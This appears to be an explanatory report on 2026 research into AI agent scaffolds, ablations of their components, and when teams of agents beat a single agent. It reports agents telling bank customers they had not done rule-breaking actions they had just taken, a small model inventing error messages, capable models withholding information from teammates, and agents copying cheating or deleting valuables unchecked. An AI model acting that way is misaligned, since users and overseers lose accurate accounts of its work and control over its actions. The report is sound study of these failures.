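An agent that completes its task may still break a rule while doing it. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested this in a simulated bank in November 2026. Four open-weight models handled 156 customer requests in each of five scaffolds, working from a manual with rules based partly on European law. A program checked the actions the agent carried out and the messages it sent. A case counted as correct if the agent did nothing forbidden and didn't refuse anything it should have done.

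The first scaffold looked up the relevant records in advance and asked the model for a list of actions and a message to the customer. The second was an ordinary tool loop with the whole manual in the prompt. Each of the other three made one change to that loop. In one, the agent had to search for the rules. In another, it received a long customer history. In the last, a second copy of the model reviewed the agent's actions and messages before they took effect.

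| Model | Lowest share of correct cases | Highest share of correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1% (search for rules) | 93.6% (reviewer) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.6% (tool loop) | 92.9% (reviewer) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.7% (search for rules) | 93.6% (records in advance) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.8% (search for rules or long history) | 89.7% (reviewer) |

Of the four models, Qwen had the best record with a reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. This suggests that the effect varies between models, but the evidence is not conclusive, since a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

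Across all four models, the reviewer cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%. It didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate requests, but it required about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It didn't help with the rule that customers have 14 days to withdraw from a loan, probably because it miscounted days just as the agents did. Huyut suggests checking such dates with ordinary code. The models were moderate in size and ran without reasoning, so stronger ones might make fewer of these errors.

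In 26% of the cases with a violation, the agent told the customer that it hadn't done what it had just done. Typically, it processed a loan withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer that it couldn't because the deadline had passed. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had followed the rule. The test may have encouraged such replies, because the customer's second message was scripted and assumed that the agent had refused.

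This happened most often in the first scaffold, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several cases the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but the withdrawal was already on the list, and the scaffold carried it out.

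## Which parts of a scaffold help, and does their benefit shrink as models improve?

In controlled tests, the most useful parts of a scaffold were tools and sub-agents that suited the task. Compressing the context saved tokens but lowered scores when the context window had plenty of room. As models improve, they seem to need less help with routine work such as fixing a reported software issue. But on some harder tasks, only the strongest models benefited from a complex scaffold, so researchers disagree about whether scaffolds will matter less over time.

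### Adding one component at a time

Comparing whole scaffolds can't show which part made the difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, started with mini-SWE-agent, the minimal command-line scaffold, and added one component at a time. They tested each version on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gets a finished program and has to write its own program that behaves the same way. They added:

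- file tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files
- planning, in the form of a short task list that the model updates as it works
- skills, such as instructions for diagnosing build problems
- context compression, which moves long tool results to files, leaves short previews in the prompt, and shortens older messages if the prompt grows too long
- general sub-agents for the usual stages of software development, such as design and testing
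- task-specific sub-agents that study the original program, compare its output with the copy's, and review the finished work

The table gives changes relative to mini-SWE-agent, with scores in points out of 100.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max, score | Qwen3.7-Max, prompt tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +8% | +3.54 | +19% |
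| Task-specific sub-agents | +5.91 | +7% | +4.46 | −10% |
| Planning | Small gain | +21% | Small gain | +4% |
| Skills | Gain | +13% | Larger gain | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −54% | −3.85 | −77% |
| General sub-agents | Loss | +10% | Loss | +52% |
| All of them | +7.37 | +16% | +6.21 | +7% |

With all components combined, Qwen scored 50.25 and DeepSeek 51.35. Claude Code scored only 2.08 and 1.41 points higher, respectively, so a few simple components provided most of the benefit of a much larger product. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error, and the smaller gains could be due to chance.

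They suggest that compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. Compression was also of little use here because, without it, the average prompt was about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, far below the 350,000-token budget. The previews therefore probably did more damage than the summaries. Lewis found that shortening old tool results helped mainly in a much smaller context window.

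*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) shows how cutting off a command's output can mislead a model. Its scaffold for small models kept only the last 2,500 characters of the output and told the model how to save the rest to a file. In one test, a log's three error messages were about 4,600 characters from the end, so they were cut. The model didn't save the log and made up three plausible error messages instead. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.35.

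### Why the gains don't add up

For Qwen, the separate gains from file tools and task-specific sub-agents totaled 10.48 points, but the full version gained only 7.37. The full version also contained the two harmful components, which may explain some of the shortfall.

The benefits of useful components can also overlap. If better file tools and a final review would each have fixed the same failed program, adding both helps no more on that program than adding one.

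One component can also change another's effect. Compression alone cut Qwen's prompt tokens by 54%, yet the full version used 16% more than the minimal scaffold. Compression may have had less to remove in the full version because the file tools limit how much text each read returns and sub-agents keep their own reading out of the main context. Removing one component at a time from the full version would show how much each contributes there, but Hu and colleagues don't report that test, so the full version might do even better without compression.

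### How the components changed the agents' work

More tool calls didn't reliably improve the score. Task-specific sub-agents raised Qwen's tool calls by 116% and its score by almost 6 points, but with general sub-agents, its tool calls rose by 51% and its score fell.

To copy a program, an agent has to run the original with different inputs and see what it does. With the minimal scaffold, agents often ran too few of these tests or spent their budget on too many narrow ones. When copying jq, a program for processing data files, the minimal agent ran 133 tests, and its copy passed 25% of the benchmark's checks. With all the components, the agent ran 43 tests, and its copy passed 68%. When copying the calendar program calcurse, the agent ran 3 tests with the minimal scaffold and 45 with all the components, and the share of checks passed rose from 62% to 75%. Hu and colleagues picked these two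 cases as illustrations. Across all of Qwen's runs, task-specific sub-agents made very low and very high test counts less common.

Those sub-agents suit ProgramBench because most of the task is comparing two programs' outputs. They would not help an agent move a dentist appointment. A sub-agent that checks the practice's confirmation against the calendar entry would be a closer equivalent, but no one has measured its benefit.

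### Planning with ordinary code

A scaffold can also make decisions that people usually leave to the model. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) tested this in a version of Battleship with some unreliable observations. The simplest program estimated where the ships were and fired at the most likely square, winning 27 of 54 games. A second version, which could also ask questions, chose the shot or question that would best narrow down the ships' positions and won 40 games. Neither version called a language model.

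The 95% intervals for these two win rates overlap slightly, although Jung and Son write that they don't. Even so, if the games were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

Another version called a small language model when the program's confidence was low, which happened on 4.3% of turns. It won 29 games, about as many as it did without the model. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, won 42 games without any planning code, but the scaffold had to call it every turn. So a capable model could replace the planner, though it would cost more to run.

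Battleship suits this approach because its rules are complete and a program can calculate the probabilities. Most errands aren't fully defined by rules, but parts of them are, such as counting the days until a cancellation deadline.

### The case that stronger models need less

A scaffold may include instructions for the model to inspect a file before editing it, or to test its work afterwards. If a newer model does this anyway, the instructions only take up space.

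On software issues, the gaps between scaffolds narrowed as the model improved. Hu and colleagues compared leaderboard scores for successive Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.47 with Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.60 points to 4.07.

They also ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 issues from a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode solved 18 more issues than mini-SWE-agent (about 6 percentage points) with the weakest of five Qwen models, and 8 more (2.67 points) with the strongest. This drop could partly be due to chance. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's lead first grew and then shrank to less than a point.

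In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) test more clearly which kinds of help become unnecessary. They automatically developed a specialised scaffold for each of three kinds of task, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B, then gave the same scaffolds to two stronger models. The table gives success rates with a minimal scaffold, then with the specialised one.

| Task | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
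|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 31% → 39% | 76% → 77% | 83% → 84% |
| Tasks across simulated apps | 27% → 48% | 75% → 91% | 96% → 95% |
| Finding the ingredients for a chemical | 12% → 38% | 31% → 56% | 50% → 66% |

The average gain falls from 18 points to 14 and then 5. Each figure comes from a single run, with 100 tasks each for spreadsheets and chemistry and 56 groups of three tasks for the apps. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. The scaffolds also targeted the small model's mistakes, which could make them less useful to the other models.

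The spreadsheet scaffold mostly enforced good habits, such as reopening a workbook after saving it, and the stronger models gained almost nothing from it. The chemistry scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions and a program that checks whether a proposed molecule is valid, and GPT-5.6 Sol still gained 16 points with it. Help with procedure may therefore become redundant sooner than information and tools the model lacks.

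### The case that stronger models gain more

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, whose 54 practical jobs require an agent to use existing software projects. Stronger models did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but weaker ones generally did not. On the full ProgramBench set, switching to OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.80 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.34. On software issues, it had raised their scores by 2.67 points and less than one point, respectively.

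A complex scaffold gives the model more decisions to make, such as when to delegate or which skill to load, and a weak model may make them badly. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% with the minimal scaffold and 15.9% in Claude Code.

Other studies also found larger gains for stronger models, as Starace did on GAIA's harder questions. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), guidance that a scaffold had built up from earlier tasks raised three Claude Opus models' scores by 3.7 to 4.5 points, compared with 1.1 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.8 for GPT-OSS. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a more informative scaffold raised GPT-5 mini's score on a hard type of task from 17.1 to 61.0, while the open-weight models mostly stayed at zero.

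### What the type of task explains

The type of task helps explain why the same ten models and two scaffolds gave different patterns. Fixing an issue usually means changing a few functions by following a familiar routine, and Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically for this kind of work. Copying a whole program can take tens of thousands of lines of code and many decisions about what to examine and build first.

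The benchmarks also differ in ways other than task type. ProgramBench is newer and less familiar to the models. Hu and colleagues also cut its limit from 1,000 steps to 300, which may have hurt the minimal scaffold most because its agents sometimes used all their steps testing the original program. They ran every model with reasoning turned off, so some components may have supplied planning that the model could have done itself. Task type also can't explain why OpenCode's lead on software issues rose and then fell across the DeepSeek models.

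The results may differ because a scaffold helps most when a model is good enough to use it but not so good that it no longer needs it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* when they gave agents improved skills for software issues. The weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the mid-strength Qwen3-235B gained 19.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Qwen3-32B loaded the relevant skills only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did load them, it followed them less closely as the task went on.

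On this account, the harder the task, the stronger the models that benefit most from scaffolding. The best models have passed the point of greatest benefit on software issues but may not have reached it on ProgramBench. If so, the gains on ProgramBench should also shrink as models improve. Testing this would require a series of models stronger than the open-weight ones Hu and colleagues used.

### Small models on a home computer

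Very small models seem to contradict this account, because a good scaffold can help them a lot. Wang and Huang's study compared Mingbird, a scaffold for models that run on an ordinary graphics card, with Goose, OpenCode and the lightweight agent-mini on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or writing a report. A program scored the finished files from 0 to 1. Model size is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

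| Model size | Mingbird | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.821 | 0.271 |
| 4 billion | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| 12 billion | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| 35 billion | 0.941 | 0.896 |

Mingbird did better with the 2-billion-parameter model than the other scaffolds did with the 12-billion-parameter one. However, Wang and Huang built Mingbird and wrote the tasks, and they tested only one model of each size. In a later study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), they ran five scaffolds on four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird again had the highest average at every size, but the results were inconclusive on whether its advantage grows or shrinks with model size.

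Mingbird may help weak models because much of it works even when they don't follow instructions. In the later study, turning off a rule that blocks repeated tool calls lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411, and 8 of 18 tasks ended with none of the required files.

Mingbird's completion checks, which look for missing files or failed tests when the model signals that it has finished, mattered less than its makers had thought. In the first study, the full set added 0.152 to the 2-billion-parameter model's score. In the second, turning off all six executable checks changed the average score by no more than 0.117 at any model size, and each change could have been due to chance.

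The second study also found that 127 of 357 usable runs across the five scaffolds produced none of the required files. Of those 127 runs, 85 ended normally, without an error, so an owner should look at the files.

### Moving the benefit into the model

If scaffolds mostly teach good habits, developers can try to build those habits into the model, for example by training it inside the scaffold. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a detailed scaffold beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a sparse one by 14.1 points.

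A model trained in one scaffold may learn methods that work only in that scaffold. To avoid this, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trained its model in a variety of small scaffolds. Variety may not be enough, though. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), training across several scaffolds improved performance modestly in those scaffolds but not significantly in one left out of training. The choice of scaffold at test time affected performance much more than the training did.

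Ye and colleagues tried distillation, which trains one model to imitate another system's behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B worked through practice tasks with only a command line. Before each step took effect, GPT-5.6 Sol checked it against guidance from the specialised scaffold and, if necessary, rewrote it as a step Qwen could take on the command line. The researchers then trained Qwen on the corrected runs and removed both GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialised scaffold.

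Qwen's average success rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model with the specialised scaffold. The trained Qwen also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens, depending on the task. The 44.3% comes from three versions of Qwen, each trained on one kind of task. A single version trained on all three averaged 35.8%.

Training transferred habits to the model more easily than knowledge. On spreadsheets and simulated apps, the trained model did better than the untrained model with the scaffold. On chemistry, it reached 30%, compared with 38% for the untrained model with the scaffold, which still provided reaction knowledge and a molecule checker.

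The corrections helped only if Qwen could carry them out. Training Qwen on GPT-5.6 Sol's own chemistry runs left its success rate at 12%. Training it on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the specialised scaffold lowered the rate to 3%, because Qwen kept requesting tools it no longer had.

Distillation requires access to the model's parameters, so Claude and ChatGPT subscribers can't do it. But if the model's developer does something similar, subscribers' old instructions may become unnecessary after a model update. Ye and colleagues don't expect scaffolds to disappear, since a model still needs something to run its tools and manage its context.

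### Models that rewrite scaffolds

A model can also improve the scaffold without changing any model's parameters. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models rewrite a simple scaffold for a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to change the code and test it on practice tasks. Huang and colleagues then scored each model's scaffold on 448 new tasks.

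| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Most of the improvement came from adding web search tools, an obvious omission from the starting scaffold, which had no dedicated search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and clean up pages. Search tasks make up two-fifths of the overall score and account for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. Office work improved little, perhaps because it needs more specialised procedures. Huang and colleagues had also chosen tasks sensitive to changes in the scaffold, so ordinary work might improve less.

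GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 for less than $40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 39.1 for less than a dollar. Some models made good changes early and harmful ones later. When Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. Owners who let an agent edit its own scaffold should keep the old version and test both on several kinds of task.

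The choice of model may matter less for smaller edits. Lin and colleagues had seven models update an agent's skills and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memories too. The average gains from the best and worst models' updates differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark.

A better scaffold may also make a model more reliable without letting it solve much that it couldn't solve before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model with an improved scaffold beat a 120-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold by 16.05 points on legal tasks when each had one attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model led by 4 points. The one-attempt result is the relevant one for a task like booking a dentist appointment, where the user depends on the first attempt.

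### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

People also keep improving scaffolds by hand, sometimes releasing several versions a day. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026) tested whether this helped Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

The releases solved 30.5% of the issues on average, with no statistically significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases had the best result, 39%. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. The later releases had longer instructions and took more turns.

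With only 50 issues, the study could have missed an improvement of a few points. Developers also add features that this benchmark doesn't test, and later releases may suit newer Qwen models better. But some of the extra tokens brought no benefit on these issues. Version 0.1.5, released one day after version 0.1.4, used 52% more tokens and solved the same share of issues, 26%. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool results. The project's automatic tests passed because they checked whether the software worked, not how many tokens an agent used.

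Coding agents often update themselves, so an owner may not notice that the scaffold has changed. If an agent suddenly becomes worse or more expensive, running a few familiar tasks in the previous release can show whether the update caused the change.

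## When do several agents do better than one?

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent. If the team also gets better results, the improvement may come from the extra tokens, the way the agents divided the work, or both. A single agent with the same token budget could have read more documents, checked its answer or tried again, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget.

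The largest study of this question found that teams of agents did much better than single agents on tasks with independent parts and much worse on tasks where each step depended on the last. The difference was small on many other tasks.

### Spending or coordination?

The best-known figures in favour of teams come from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sent out sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4 to search in parallel. This team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own set of research questions. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

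Anthropic also found that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent given as many tokens as a multi-agent system might still have done worse, because its context window might have filled up first.

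Researchers also have to decide what "the same budget" means. In a pilot reported in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Yang and Shi counted only the tokens that the agents wrote, including hidden reasoning, because equalising all tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. An owner who pays for both kinds of token would learn more from a comparison at equal cost, and a user with a deadline may care only about time.

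Yang and Shi also review earlier tests with equal budgets or known costs, which mostly favour a single agent. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer often beat a debate between agents. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a multi-agent system the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent did at least as well at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, at up to ten times the cost. The exception was a set of hard mathematics questions.

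### The case for many agents

In October 2026, Anthropic gave its hosted agent service dynamic workflows, in which a program coordinates the agents. To demonstrate them, it hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found 14 to 27 bugs per run, while a workflow consistently found 66, according to *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

Neither this report nor a machine-written French summary, Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), gives the token budgets, so the test can't show whether the gain came from coordination or from using more tokens. A simple alternative would be to run the single agent several times and combine its lists. If each run found a random 27 of the 70 bugs, six runs would find about 66. If each run found 14, reaching that total would take 13 runs. Real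 runs would often find the same easy bugs, so the number of runs needed is probably higher, but the workflow may have used more tokens than six ordinary runs. The reports also don't mention false alarms, which a person would have to check.

The task does suit a team. At roughly ten tokens per line, the code would come to more than a million tokens, too many for one agent to examine closely in a single context window. An agent can also spot many bugs by reading only a small part of the code.

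*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A researcher and dozens of agents had written the first such proof in September, using about 6 billion output tokens over 11 days. The 1,000 agents used a third as many tokens, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

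These savings don't show that 1,000 agents are more efficient than dozens, because the second team ran a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the first project. It also received a list of 60 statements to prove, which already divided much of the work. The clearer benefit of more agents is speed. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a single agent would need about 230 days just to write 2 billion tokens.

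Proofs are unusually easy to divide. Once the agents agree on a statement, one can prove it while another uses it, and the programming language Lean checks every step. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database, so they didn't have to message one another about everything. Coordination still mattered, and early attempts at the first proof failed when agents lost track of the project's state.

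An owner's computer may support fewer agents than the task could use. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### The case for one agent

Two weeks after the workflow announcement, Anthropic also published advice on using fewer agents. *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills often produced better work than a group of specialised sub-agents, and was often cheaper and faster. One company used about a dozen specialist agents for its customer service, which made the service slow and a consistent tone hard to maintain.

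According to Anthropic, companies often copy their organisation chart by giving each department its own sub-agent. Many designs also include separate steps for classifying a request and planning the answer, which newer models can do themselves. One clear set of instructions, four or five simple tools and firm checks on the output would often be enough.

An individual can make the same mistake by setting up a calendar agent, a browser agent and an email agent to move one dentist appointment. Each agent's context would need to include which appointment the owner meant, which mornings are free and which times the practice offers. A single agent with a skill for the booking site would have all of this in one context. Arimura had a better reason for separating his six agents, which was to limit what each could access.

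Anthropic still recommends sub-agents in three situations:

- A single agent's results get measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, and the agent won't need their details afterwards.
- The agent struggles to choose among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

More capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were instructed to maximise their group's revenue and could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information. Explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information.

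### The largest controlled comparison

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions and tools the same and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
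- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task over several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send each other some messages.

This made 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement across six benchmarks. The table gives average success rates for a single agent and two of the teams.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
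|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | about 62% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

The decentralised team did best on office tasks, with 66.4%, and reached 34.7% on web searches. Averaged over all the tasks and all four kinds of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

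The large gain in financial analysis came from dividing up the research. A single agent searched the news, then opened company filings, and ran out of steps before it had gathered enough information. In the centralised team, one agent read the news and regulations, another read the filings, and a third studied the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. The multi-agent team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the financial and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, so they attribute the opposite results to how much each step depended on the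 previous one.

In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but the centralised teams must still have used more tokens in total than single agents. The two had nearly the same overall success rate, about 46%, yet the teams achieved only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The extra tokens make the teams' losses on planning more convincing, but may also account for part of their gain on financial analysis.

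### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule to predict when a team would help. They fitted a formula that estimates a system's success rate from the model, the task and the arrangement of agents. Two of its terms include the number of agents:

0.040*a* − 0.236*Pa*

Here *a* measures the number of agents, and *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The terms cancel when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, the formula predicts that adding agents makes the results worse.

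This threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, so with the other number held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second term is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

The most robust result from the formula is that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. Kim and colleagues count this as support for the threshold, but it would be true even if teams helped equally at every level of difficulty.

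In a further check on software issues and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best kind of team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the typical margin of error was about 20 percentage points. The final formula also includes data from both benchmarks, so the check was not fully independent.

The table shows why the 45% threshold can't replace examining the task itself. On command-line work, a single agent scored well below 45%, but the centralised team did worse than the single agent. On office work, a single agent scored well above 45%, but the decentralised team did slightly better. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

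### A test with users in the conversation

None of those benchmarks involved a user. A personal agent's owner may supply information late, change the request or ask for something the rules forbid. Yang and Shi therefore tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. In the telecoms tasks, the customer could also change settings on a device.

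Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and an adviser interpreted the company's rules. All three used the same model. Yang and Shi set the team's token limit above what any single agent had used in earlier runs.

Six small models took part in about 7,950 conversations. In 13 combinations of model and company, the team passed basic checks that it was working properly. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and about the same in one. In the 12 combinations used for the main estimate, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% interval 12 to 44).

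Two combinations were clearly below the 45% threshold, where the rule predicts that a team should help. In both, the team did worse:

| Model, on telecoms tasks | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% |

Many conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens. Removing the limit helped, but the team then at best matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as many tokens. The adviser was there mainly to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it didn't measurably do so.

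A design flaw makes these results less general. Only the database agent received the tool descriptions, so the orchestrator had to plan without them. Across the 13 combinations, the database agent carried out only 25% of its orders exactly as written, and some orders named tools that didn't exist. When Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the descriptions in a small trial, the share rose to 72%, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with them.

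A better team might therefore have come closer to the single agent, but someone who sets up a similar team at home could easily make the same mistake. The experiment also couldn't settle whether teams help less as models improve, which is part of Kim and colleagues' rule.

### How many agents?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size. They used between 1 and 32 agents, all running the same Kimi model, to build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Agents used the fewest tokens each, on average, when there were about eight of them.

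In Wu and colleagues' tests, total token use kept rising as they added agents, so a single agent was the cheapest. The total can rise even as the average per agent falls. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens on an application and eight agents use 400,000 between them, the average falls to 50,000 but the bill is four times as high. Wu and colleagues also note that their measure doesn't capture the quality of the result or the time it takes, so it can't show that eight agents do the best work.

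Kim and colleagues measured the success of teams of up to nine agents. The weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five in a centralised team and peaked with even fewer in a decentralised one. The number of steps grew faster than the number of agents. According to their formula, doubling the size of a large team would multiply the steps by about 3.3. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for its own work.

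The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a far larger budget and could exchange results through a database. The right number of agents therefore depends on how many parts the task has and how much information the agents need to share.

Anthropic's 2025 research system used one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four sub-agents making 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex questions. Anthropic added these rules because early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. The numbers may not suit current models, but setting a limit in the instructions is still an easy precaution.

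### Which tasks suit a team?

The first thing to check is whether an agent can finish one part of the task without the results of the others, because this test has the strongest support in the studies above. The other features in the table have weaker evidence but can help when the answer isn't obvious.

| Feature | Suggests several agents | Suggests one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Links between the parts | Getting quotes from ten insurers | Finding a dentist slot, booking it and updating the calendar |
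| Amount of material | Too much for one context window | Fits comfortably in one |
| Checking the results | A test can check each part | Only someone who knows the whole task can judge a part |
| Results so far | One agent often misses things | One agent usually succeeds |
| Time and cost | A quick answer is worth paying for | The owner can wait |
| The owner's involvement | A written brief contains everything the agents need | The owner is likely to add or change details |
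| Access | Different parts need different permissions | Every part needs the same accounts |

Many tasks need several agents at some stages and a single agent at others. Ten agents can collect insurance quotes at the same time, but one agent should compare them, because a low price may come with a high excess.

The division of work among the agents also has to be clear. When Anthropic's research system gave its sub-agents only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, and two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Task messages that give each agent its own period, sources and answer format make such overlaps less likely.

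An owner can give one agent and a team the same ten contracts, whose deadlines the owner already knows, then compare the deadlines found and the tokens used. If the team does better but uses three times as many tokens, the owner could run the single agent twice more, asking it to look for anything it missed. If that closes the gap, the extra tokens explain the team's advantage.

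## What goes wrong when agents run with little supervision?

Agents that run unattended can waste one another's work, agree on a wrong answer, fight over a shared computer or copy a teammate's cheating. Researchers have observed all of these failures in laboratory tests, usually under conditions they created themselves, so the results show how such failures happen but not how often. Two widely reported accidents among individual users had simpler causes. In each case, an agent was able to delete or give away something valuable, and nothing outside the model stopped it.

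### Teams that search and teams that build

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one that went fairly well, 45 agents each had a virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same request to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were both valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

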